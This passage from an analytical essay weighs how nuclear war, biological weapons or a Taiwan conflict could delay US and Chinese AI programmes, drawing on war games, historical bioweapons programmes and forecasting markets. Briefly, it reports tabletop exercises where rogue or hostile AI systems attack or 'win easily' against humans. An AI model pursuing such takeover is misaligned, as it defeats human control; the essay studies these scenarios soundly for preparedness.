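The CSIS games ended with a ceasefire or a general nuclear exchange, and their designers did not estimate the economic damage. The effect of nuclear use on an AI programme must therefore largely be inferred from how the programme's parts work.

The Chinese teams that were losing typically used 12 to 30 nuclear weapons. One team fired 48 at American ships because its missiles could not follow a moving target, so it had to cover every place the ships might be. Such attacks would leave data centres in both countries untouched.

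Most of the direct damage would be in Taiwan. Mark Cancian and his colleagues estimated that the strikes there killed between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians, although nearly all were aimed at troops outside the cities. The war would already have closed the fabs by the third week. The nuclear strikes would mainly make them harder to reopen, because engineers would probably flee. A short interruption in chip supply could then become a delay of two years or more, as in the earlier calculation for destroyed fabs.

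Even a small number of nuclear weapons could put electricity supplies at risk over a large area. Two Chinese teams began the war with a nuclear burst high above the Earth, which kills nobody directly but sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines. The pulse can reach anything in line of sight, which for a burst at height h means everything within about √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. From 100 kilometres above Taiwan, it would reach about 1,100 kilometres, far enough to include Shanghai. From 200 kilometres, it would reach about 1,600 kilometres and include South Korea's memory factories. The pulse weakens towards the edge of this area, and it is uncertain how much modern equipment would fail.

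Shipping companies and insurers would probably avoid the region, so memory chips might not leave South Korea even if the factories were undamaged. Foreign researchers would go home, and some other researchers would leave the big cities out of fear. Governments would want engineers for missile defence and secure communications, and would have a strong reason to take over their countries' surviving compute. AI work would probably continue under military direction, with a delay similar to that caused by losing Taiwan's chips.

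### An exchange that destroys cities and power grids

Matthew Cancian's example of a large nuclear exchange is one weapon on each of the 100 largest cities in each country. An exchange like that would do enormous damage to AI development even if neither side targeted it. Two of the five largest American data centres are in Memphis and Atlanta, which would both be on the American list. Another is in Abilene, which has a bomber base that could be a target. TSMC and Intel have their most advanced American fabs in and around Phoenix, the country's fifth-largest city, and most leading researchers in both countries work in a handful of big cities.

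Remote sites might survive, such as Google's at Pryor in Oklahoma or Huawei's at Horinger. But Horinger is roughly 300 kilometres downwind of the silo field in Inner Mongolia, and ground-level explosions at the silos could cover it with fallout.

The surviving chips would need power. The United States uses nearly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If a tenth of that remained, a one-gigawatt data centre would take about 2% of what was left, so the government could run one large AI site. But hospitals, water pumps and food storage would need the power more, and it might not be available where the data centre is. Gas turbines at the site would help only if the pipelines supplying them still worked.

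Copies of the trained models would survive outside the cities, but many of the people who understood them would be dead, injured or looking for their families. Banks, cloud companies and investors could no longer pay for new data centres. Imports would depend on whether Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had stayed out of the exchange, and on whether the United States or China still had ports and anything to sell.

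A government in this position would prioritise food, shelter and preparing for the next attack. It might keep a small AI project for intelligence, cyberattacks or relief planning. Building larger models would probably have to wait until the grid and chip supply had recovered, which could easily take ten years or more. Companies and governments elsewhere could continue developing AI in the meantime.

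### A general war with severe climate effects

A general war would be worse still if it drew in Russia. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about 9,745 warheads in the military stockpiles of the nine nuclear powers, about 4,012 of them deployed. Smoke from burning cities could rise high enough to block sunlight for years. Climate scientists disagree about how much smoke would get that high and how far temperatures would fall, but severe cooling would ruin harvests even in countries that were not attacked.

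Chip factories would be among the last industries to recover, because they need suppliers in many countries and customers rich enough to buy the chips. A country short of food would use its fuel and ships to get food long before it imported lithography machines. Electricity might be easier to get than in the previous case, because hydroelectric dams and some nuclear plants would survive and many of the people and businesses they supplied would be gone, though solar panels would produce less under dark skies.

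The loss of expertise would be a bigger problem. After 20 years of farming or repairing roads, chip engineers would have forgotten much of their unwritten knowledge or died without training anyone. Installed chips would also wear out.

Governments that survived might have no interest in AI for a generation. The first to regain interest could be in the Southern Hemisphere, where cooling would probably be milder, but these countries have few advanced chips today. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts that a global nuclear war would set civilisation back by decades or centuries, after which people would probably face similar choices about superintelligence again. A setback that long would count as a halt, even though the idea of AI would survive.

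### Whether the survivors would race again

The case for a long halt rests mainly on chip-making. Collins and Erickson thought the industry would need about five years to recover from the loss of Taiwan, even if the rest of the world economy could still help. After a general nuclear war, there might be no economy capable of building a modern chip factory, even if many textbooks and models survived.

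Cotton-Barratt disagrees about the lasting effect. He thinks a nuclear war would badly damage the economy but would fall far short of killing everyone and would leave most technological progress intact. He expects the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for caution. He makes this argument in a footnote about whether nuclear war might be good if it stopped humanity from building dangerous AI. He offers no model of how industry would recover.

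A country could regain its prewar effective compute using only its surviving chips if its methods improved fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that it can still power a fifth of its chips, a tenth of those fail every year, and it makes no new ones. If its researchers improve their methods by 30% a year, effective compute grows by 17% a year and returns to the prewar level after about ten years. If methods improve by 100% a year, the recovery takes less than three years, and if they don't improve, it never happens.

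Cotton-Barratt's view is plausible for a country that keeps some laboratories and part of its power grid working. Such a country could run its old models, make them more efficient and perhaps train new ones before it could manufacture any advanced chips. A society facing famine would struggle to do any of this, and even the 30% rate assumes people have time and electricity for experiments. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how destructive the war would be.

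It is less certain what the survivors would want. In response to a footnote in Cotton-Barratt's essay, one reader objected that people who had lived through a catastrophe might fear dangerous technology and try hard to avoid another disaster. Cotton-Barratt found this plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less so for a nuclear war. He thought the survivors of a war might instead create a world government to prevent another.

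History offers some support to both of them. After Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed international control of atomic energy, failed to agree and built thousands of bombs. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, has never built a bomb, though the United States occupied it at first and protected it afterwards. If the two AI powers survived as enemies and nobody could enforce a ban on them, their situation would be closer to the American and Soviet one.

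### Why an attacker cannot count the damage as a gain

An attacker gains in the AI race only if its rival loses more than it does. In the CSIS games, even a thousand American warheads did not prevent Chinese retaliation, and a Chinese attack on American cities would leave far more American weapons available to retaliate. If world compute is set at 100 units, Epoch AI's shares give the United States 72 and China 10. An exchange that destroyed nine-tenths of the compute in both countries would leave them with 7.2 and 1. The ratio between them would still be 7.2 to 1, but the rest of the world's share would rise from 18% to about 69%. Both countries would have wrecked their AI programmes, and someone else might take the lead.

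Even an unanswered strike would hurt the country that launched it. An American attack on China's cities could send smoke around the hemisphere and fallout over Japan and South Korea, whose factories supply American AI companies. A Chinese attack would destroy the American companies that design many of the chips Chinese companies use.

A government that is certain to lose the AI race might still find nuclear escalation attractive because the outcome is unpredictable. If each country's AI development could be delayed by anything from five to fifteen years, the gap between them afterwards might be several years in either direction, and a country that had been seven months behind could come out well ahead. Losing Chinese teams took the same kind of gamble over Taiwan.

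The gamble makes sense only for leaders who think a rival's dominance would be worse than the war. In the earlier example of a preventive strike, doing nothing carried an expected loss of 60. If leaders rated the resulting nuclear exchange as a loss of more than 60, a strike would not be worth launching even if it were certain to end the rival's programme. Leaders who expected a rival's superintelligence to kill their whole population might accept the exchange, but they would need to believe that no third country would build superintelligence while their own country was recovering.

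## Biological weapons in a war between AI powers

A government that would risk nuclear war to avoid defeat might also consider using biological weapons. Some writers think a losing state could release them as a last resort. Others suggest that a weak state might want them as a cheap deterrent, or that AI could make them easier to develop. Unlike bombs, a pandemic would damage an AI programme by harming people and trade, while leaving chips, models and buildings intact.

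### A last resort for the losing side

The claim that a losing state would use biological weapons comes largely from people who study threats to human survival. Shulman (2020) wrote in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* that countries fighting an all-out nuclear war would be more likely to use other weapons of mass destruction, including pandemic diseases. His evidence was that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons for such a war.

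A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the stronger claim that in an all-out war, the chance of a state releasing its whole hidden arsenal "skyrockets". The commenter added that the war would also disrupt defences against disease. The post's author asked for evidence, but the commenter gave none in the next reply.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. But they thought a war between great powers, or the collapse of the treaty banning biological weapons, could give states a reason to try. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines the United States and China developing lethal biological weapons during an arms race over Taiwan and AGI,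 followed by a catastrophic war. Martin says the report's estimates of how likely such scenarios are come from intuition.

The last-resort claim has little historical support. Hitler forbade work on offensive biological weapons, although the SS pursued them anyway, and Germany was defeated in 1945 without using them. Japan was the only country to use them on a large scale, in China during the Second World War. Its attacks on towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Japan surrendered in 1945 without releasing disease in the United States. Neither country is a perfect test, because Germany had little to release and Japan's leaders still hoped to survive a surrender. Leaders who expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy their country might show less restraint.

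A biological attack would be a poor way to stop a rival's AI programme. A pandemic would stop the programme only if too few people were left to run it, and the attacker could not control how many people fell ill or when.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which ran from the 1920s until 1992, was by far the largest known. According to Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, it employed tens of thousands of people, while most countries' programmes employed fewer than 100. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet government joined it but secretly continued its programme, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

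American intelligence agencies had badly underestimated the programme. A former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The programme also endangered Soviet citizens. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that pathogens escaped from the programme's laboratories several times, and one accident, in Sverdlovsk in 1979, killed at least 66 people.

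Historians know much less about what the weapons were for. Shulman describes them as strategic weapons for an all-out war, but Cross and Carus find so little information about Soviet doctrine that they question whether the armed forces ever worked out how to use them in battle. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without using them, but this is only weak evidence against the last-resort claim because its leaders were not losing a war at the time.

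The Soviet case shows that a great power can hide a large arsenal for years while belonging to the treaty that forbids it. The United States ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Cross and Carus include China among the few countries that have had a large military programme. In April 2025 the US government said that some Chinese activities raised concerns about compliance with the Convention. It said that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today, but did not say the same of China.

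### A deterrent that has to stay secret

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that rogue governments might want a biological weapon as a "fail-deadly deterrent", which would bring catastrophe on everyone if an enemy destroyed the government that held it. According to the essay, this is most likely where a government cannot get more targeted weapons, such as nuclear ones. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so the argument applies mainly to other countries. A state with no nuclear weapons and no hope of matching American or Chinese AI might see a biological weapon as its only protection.

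Cross and Carus reject the idea that biological weapons can replace nuclear ones. To deter an enemy, a state has to make its threat known, but disclosing a biological arsenal would mean admitting to a breach of the Convention. Only the United States and Egypt have ever disclosed a programme while it was active. Rivals would also struggle to judge how serious the threat was, because countries rarely keep stockpiles to count. Large programmes have usually relied instead on factories that could fill weapons when needed. Britain, France and the United States all gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence.

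Biberman (2021) argues in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* that a state faces drawbacks whether it hides its capability or reveals it, and that revealing it gives up strategic surprise. A government could try to avoid choosing between the two by hinting at a weapon without confirming it. But a hint might frighten its rivals into attacking first, and they would have much more international support than they would for attacking a data centre.

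### What AI adds

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that rogue actors would find it easier to cause a catastrophe if AI systems with the skills of expert virologists became widespread. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to do most valuable computer work by 2027 and to make biological weapons much easier to develop. Several speakers at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol had similar fears about non-experts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Participants also wanted governments to treat any increase in biological weapons activity as an early warning. These are all expert judgements about where the technology is heading, and none measures how much AI helps.

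Cross and Carus reviewed the evidence in October 2025. They called AI's effect on the threat "untested and unproven" and knew of no public test in a practical setting. A few months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The difference was not meaningful, although the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current ones could do.

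Developers' assessments of their own models are more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats that model as having "High" capability in biology, which the company defines as being able to meaningfully help novices create known threats. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Neither assessment shows that anyone could complete a weapon.

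Evidence about novices is also a poor guide to what states would do. The Soviet Union and the United States built large programmes without AI, because they had scientists, laboratories and money. AI might let a government do the same work faster or with fewer people, which would make a secret programme harder to find. But according to Cross and Carus, most states have avoided biological weapons because they saw little military use for them, and better technology does not by itself give a government a reason to want them. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had programmes since 1900. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s and has since fallen, despite enormous advances in biology. These figures may be too low, because they rely partly on the same kind of intelligence that missed most of the Soviet programme.

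### Why a great power would probably not use them

A contagious disease would probably spread back to the country that released it. The United States and China share close trading partners, and COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months. Cross and Carus expect that experience to discourage governments from releasing a pandemic disease. But Biberman argues that new technology is solving the problems of delivery and precision that once made biological weapons impractical. Fearon doubts that anyone could easily design a disease to strike only chosen groups, though he counts it as a risk. He worries slightly less about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents, partly because states can deter one another.

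Disease is also slow. Chinese teams that lost in the CSIS war games usually faced defeat within about five weeks. An epidemic might take longer than that to weaken American forces, and by then it could be weakening Chinese forces too.

Victims of a biological attack may not know who was responsible, or even that anyone attacked them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2* argues that delayed symptoms and plausible denials make threats of retaliation less credible. This could tempt a government that wanted to harm an enemy secretly, but it would not help one that wanted to force an enemy to stop fighting or pause an AI project. The uncertainty could also start a conflict by accident, since each government might suspect the other if a natural outbreak began during a crisis.

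An attacker could not count on remaining anonymous, and the United States has never ruled out a nuclear response to a biological attack. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would formally rule out a nuclear response to an American biological attack, but American leaders could hardly rely on that promise after killing large numbers of Chinese civilians.

Violating the Convention would also do a state political harm, but the Convention has no inspection system that could have caught the Soviet programme. Cross and Carus think it has held mainly because states saw little value in the weapons they were giving up. If they are right, it would offer little protection against a government that came to see them as useful. Fearon finds no agreement among specialists about why armies have used these weapons so rarely, so it is hard to know whether armies would show the same restraint in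 a war over superintelligence.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 confirmed or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, most of them before the Biological Weapons Convention. Cross and Carus expect any future use to be small and secret, for assassinations, sabotage or attacks on crops and livestock. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, includes AI researchers among the people an attacker might target, by biological or other means.

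### How a pandemic would affect AI development

COVID-19 offers limited evidence of how a pandemic affects chip supply. World chip sales rose by about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. The chip shortages of those years came largely from a surge in demand for electronics and from carmakers cancelling orders too early. Outbreaks also closed some plants. In 2021, for example, Malaysian factories that package and test chips shut or ran with fewer staff, and carmakers around the world had to cut production.

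During the COVID-19 pandemic, employers kept the most important sites running by isolating the staff. Controllers of New York's power grid lived at their workplace in the spring of 2020, and workers at Shanghai's chip factories did the same during the city's lockdown two years later. AI researchers continued their work from home. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 40% more submissions than the year before, though paper counts are a crude measure of progress.

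A deliberately released disease could be much worse than COVID-19, which killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected. Most of those who died were older than the typical engineer. If a disease only kept people at home for six months, it would delay AI work by about six months, since the work could resume where it had stopped. If the disease killed a large share of specialists, employers would have to train replacements, which could take years.

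Chip factories would suffer most, because they need thousands of skilled workers on site and constant maintenance. A finished data centre needs far fewer people, but someone still has to repair its cooling and keep the power stations running. The effect on research depends on how much of the work AI systems can do. Suppose a project normally takes 12 months, with a fraction *h* of that time spent on steps that need people and the rest on steps done by machines. If only a fraction *f* of the staff can work and the machines keep their usual speed, the project takes 12 × (1 − *h* + *h*/*f*) months.

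| Share of the time that needs people | Half the staff missing | Four-fifths of the staff missing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 months | 55 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 36 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 17 months |

These figures are for a case in which the staff stay away for the whole project and the machines keep running. They suggest that a pandemic would delay AI research less in a country that had automated more of it, which would probably be the leader. If the leader needed people for half of the work and the follower for 90%, a disease that kept half the staff in each country away would delay the follower by about five months more than the leader. A follower that started a pandemic to avoid losing the AI race could therefore fall further behind.

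## What war games and forecasters expect

Analysts use war games to study whether leaders would choose to fight, and forecasts to estimate how likely a war is. Neither method can show that a war would stop an AI programme unless the game's rules allow either outcome or the forecast covers that question. Few games about the AI race leave the outcome open, and hardly anyone asks forecasters about it.

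### Losing players who start wars

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, typically has four teams. Some play governments such as the United States and China, and others play AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. Much of the evidence about how the game plays out comes from its three senior facilitators. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement led them in a structured discussion of what they had learned from 43 games.

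Late in many games, a state that was behind in AI started a conflict. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that these governments wanted to keep the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI", and that the game's developers had grown more concerned about this. The companies generally raced too. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally.

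This pattern fits the theory of preventive war, and Katzke and Futerman cite the game when they discuss how rivals would respond to an American superintelligence project. But three people's recollections are weaker evidence than a count of wars per game, and war has less serious consequences for players than for real governments. A player whose country is losing with one turn left, for example, has nothing to protect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, war games in general suffer from a strong bias towards action, and organisers struggle to measure the biases that players bring from their own backgrounds. People who sign up for a game about AI are probably more willing than real ministers to believe that superintelligence would settle everything.

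The game is even weaker evidence on whether such an attack would work. In a game like this, the facilitators largely decide what a missile strike achieves, so a ruling that it ended the leader's programme is their own opinion. A war in the last turn also leaves the victim no time to rebuild, which makes a six-month delay indistinguishable from a permanent halt. To test the assumption that a strike would end the programme, the facilitators would have to continue the game for several simulated years after the attack, let the victim pool its surviving chips and make the attacker suffer losses too.

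### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs shorter exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasted two hours, so the average group had about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that comes close to the question of attacking a rival. Players advised an American president. US intelligence agencies first told them that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it regarded as the threshold for AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

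The players' recommendations depended largely on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected it to give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, since both the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement could be wrong.

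The exercise shows how a belief about AI can push advisers towards confrontation, but not what a confrontation would achieve. Players receive the news about the American company in the second turn whatever they recommended in the first, so a team could advise sabotage and never learn whether it had worked.

Other scenarios in the series concern different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which the attacker is rogue AI. The players concluded that a response would depend heavily on preparations made before the crisis. A country's ability to keep its AI programme going through a war also depends heavily on earlier preparations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about AI and biological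 threats. Girven describes the purpose of the series as preparedness, so its results should not be read as predictions.

### Games in which play continues after an attack

AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, leading laboratories and people who work on AI safety. Another player controls the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes hostile ones. One participant has described two of these games, each with an unusual government. In one, a highly competent American administration that was alarmed about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, a competent and alarmed Chinese government would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance, and the AI systems won easily.

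Each set-up was played only once, which is very little evidence. But the simulated Chinese government had strong reasons to stop American AI and failed, and the participant thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. In a separate tabletop game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's compute partway through play. In these games, as in the exercises in MIRI's essay, an attack can succeed without ending the race. However, the results depend on how much damage the organisers think a missile does and how quickly they let a laboratory recover.

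Outsiders could judge those assumptions better if they could read the rules, and a commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks AI Futures Project to publish them. The commenter also wants the project to revise its compute forecast, arguing that China could roughly match American compute by cutting off the supply from Taiwan. That seems too pessimistic about the United States, which in the earlier calculation still had more than five times China's compute three years after the fabs were destroyed.

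A mathematical model makes such assumptions easier to see. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* represents the race as a series of games between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version each does better by sabotage, whatever the other does. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry less stable. Sabotage is the best policy in such a model because of the payoffs assigned to it. Someone who expects an attack to gain only a few months could lower that payoff and might get a different answer.

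### The odds of a war over Taiwan

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has markets on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. The essay's author believes neither market counts a blockade or any other action short of a full invasion, and says other markets gave higher odds for a more limited conflict. The author thought 22% was perhaps a little high and had bet accordingly.

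Those prices date from between June 2025 and June 2026, when Xi Jinping was 72. China has not invaded since, and less time remains before each deadline, so the chances of an invasion should have fallen unless other news has raised them. A simple way to estimate roughly how far is to assume that the yearly risk up to the end of 2027 is still what the older price implied.

| | By the end of 2027 | Before 2030 |
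|---|---|---|
| Manifold's price in the essay | 22% | 37% |
| The same risk, recalculated for October 2026 | 11–18% | 28–34% |

The lower row is calculated from older prices, so today's traders might disagree with it. It gives a range because the date of those prices is uncertain. The older prices also imply that if China had not invaded by the end of 2027, there would be a 19% chance of an invasion in the following two years. Traders therefore did not expect the danger to pass after 2027.

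Surveys of specialists often give more alarming numbers, partly because they report the share of experts who agree with a statement, not how likely those experts think it is. When the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed strategists and other experts in late 2024, about two-thirds agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from half the year before. About four in ten expected another world war in that period. An expert who puts the chance of an invasion at 55% counts the same as one who is certain, so the average probability could be well below two-thirds even when two-thirds agree.

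The chance of an invasion also differs from the chance of a war between the United States and China, because the United States might stay out and the two countries could fight over something else. If the United States had an even chance of joining a war over Taiwan, Manifold's 37% would imply about a 19% chance that the two fought over an invasion before 2030. The even chance is only an illustration, because American presidents have usually been vague about whether they would defend the island.

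These probabilities don't directly measure the risk to AI. A blockade alone could interrupt the chip supply, so an interruption is probably more likely than a US-China war. Missile strikes on data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia must be much less likely than a war, because they require the two countries to fight and then to attack each other's homelands.

Forecasters give a nuclear catastrophe much lower odds than traders give an invasion of Taiwan. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 1%. These estimates cover every nuclear-armed country and come from different people than the Taiwan prices, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that forecasters expect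 most wars over Taiwan to end without cities being destroyed. If so, a war would be much more likely to delay AI through lost chips than to halt it for a long time.

### Forecasts of AI that include war

Few forecasts of AI progress include a probability of war. The best-known exception is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published in 2023. They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions for reaching it by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the results.

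| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Industry produces cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
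| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The multiplication is correct, but the risk of war has little effect on the conclusion. Without that risk, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to just under 0.6%. The five technical conditions alone bring the estimate down to about 1%, and critics have mostly argued that these conditions are less independent than they look. For example, a country that invents AI able to do most human work could use it to design cheaper chips and robots.

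The 30% chance of derailment by war combines the chance of a war with the chance that its effects would delay AI past the 2043 deadline. A three-year delay would do that only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 2040 and 2043. For someone who expects AI in 2032, the delay would have to be more than a decade, which is far longer than the simulation of strikes on compute suggests and longer than most estimates for the loss of Taiwan.

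No Taiwan war has broken out since the essay appeared, but that is little evidence against its forecast. A 30% risk spread evenly over 20 years is less than 2% a year, or about 6% in total by October 2026. The essay's technical estimates look less accurate now. Models have become far more capable, the price of running a model of given ability has fallen steeply, and investment in chips has grown faster than most people expected in 2023. It is still uncertain whether robots will become cheap and useful in large numbers.

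Most of the newer forecasts leave out war. According to the essay on Taiwan war timelines, even the forecasts that AI Futures Project says take everything into account do not mention a conflict. In the project's original scenario, *AI 2027*, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. The essay mentions another scenario in which China blockades the island as late as 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. Neither scenario covers a war in 2028 over Taiwanese politics.

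Forecasters are sometimes right to leave war out. An analyst estimating how much a strike would delay AI, as in the strike simulation, needs a peacetime forecast for comparison. Leaving war out becomes a mistake when readers treat a peacetime date as an overall prediction. According to the essay, modellers may ignore shocks such as war, but they should say so and estimate how likely those shocks are.

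### Why a median can hide a war

Even a forecaster who allows for war may publish a date in which readers cannot see it. Take an invented case in which AI of some agreed ability will arrive in 2032 if there is peace. There is a 20% chance of a war before then, and a war would delay it by three years. The mean arrival date, the average over both possibilities, is

0.8 × 2032 + 0.2 × 2035 = 2032.6

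War moves the mean arrival date for AI by about seven months. The median, the date by which AI has an even chance of arriving, stays at 2032 because nothing changes in four cases out of five.

Real forecasters are less sure of the peacetime date, so the next table spreads it in a bell curve around 2032 and shows how far the median moves. The last column assumes the war stops AI development for good.

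| Peacetime forecast | Mean, three-year delay | Median, three-year delay | Median, permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2032 | 7 months later | No change | No change |
| Two-thirds chance of arriving within 1 year of 2032 | 7 months later | 4 months later | 4 months later |
| Two-thirds chance of arriving within 3 years of 2032 | 7 months later | 7 months later | 11 months later |

The median hardly moves when the forecaster is confident, and it moves about as far as the mean when the forecaster is very unsure. A permanent halt has no mean date, because in a fifth of cases AI never arrives. In every row, the medians for a delay and a permanent halt are within a few months of each other. Two forecasters could therefore publish nearly the same median even if one expects a war to delay AI by three years and the other expects it to stop AI permanently. To tell them apart, a reader needs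 each forecaster's estimate of the chance of war and a separate arrival date if war breaks out.

Most forecasts also give a date for when AI will reach some level anywhere in the world, which is little help in judging how a war would affect the country under attack. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, and a war delays the American programme by two years without affecting the Chinese one. The first AI at that level would then arrive only seven months later than in peacetime, but China would build it instead of the United States.

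### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters could address the assumption with conditional questions, such as how much compute American companies will have two years after a blockade that begins before 2030. A prediction market can return everyone's stake if the blockade never happens. But few people want to tie up money in a bet that will probably be cancelled, and those who bet on a world war may doubt that their winnings would be worth anything afterwards. The only discussions of AI timelines in the event of a war that the essay's author found were more than two years old, and the author would like specialists to model the subject properly.

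Anyone who tried to forecast how a war between the United States and China would affect a rival's AI programme would have few cases to learn from. Nuclear powers have fought each other directly only in limited clashes, such as those between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999. Good forecasters have mostly shown their skill on questions about events that resemble earlier ones, where the answer is known within months or a few years.

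Conditional answers are also easy to misread, because whatever makes war more likely may also affect AI. In another invented example, there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI would arrive in 2030, and its rapid progress frightens China enough that there is a 40% chance of war before then. In the other, AI would arrive in 2040, and the chance of an early war is 10%. War delays AI by three years in both worlds, yet the average arrival date is 2035 if there is a war and 2036 if there is peace.

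AI arrives a year earlier on average when there is a war, even though war always delays it, because most of the wars happen in the world where AI was advancing quickly. A forecaster could avoid being misled by this average by specifying how advanced AI is when the fighting starts, and asking for the arrival date from that point with and without the war.
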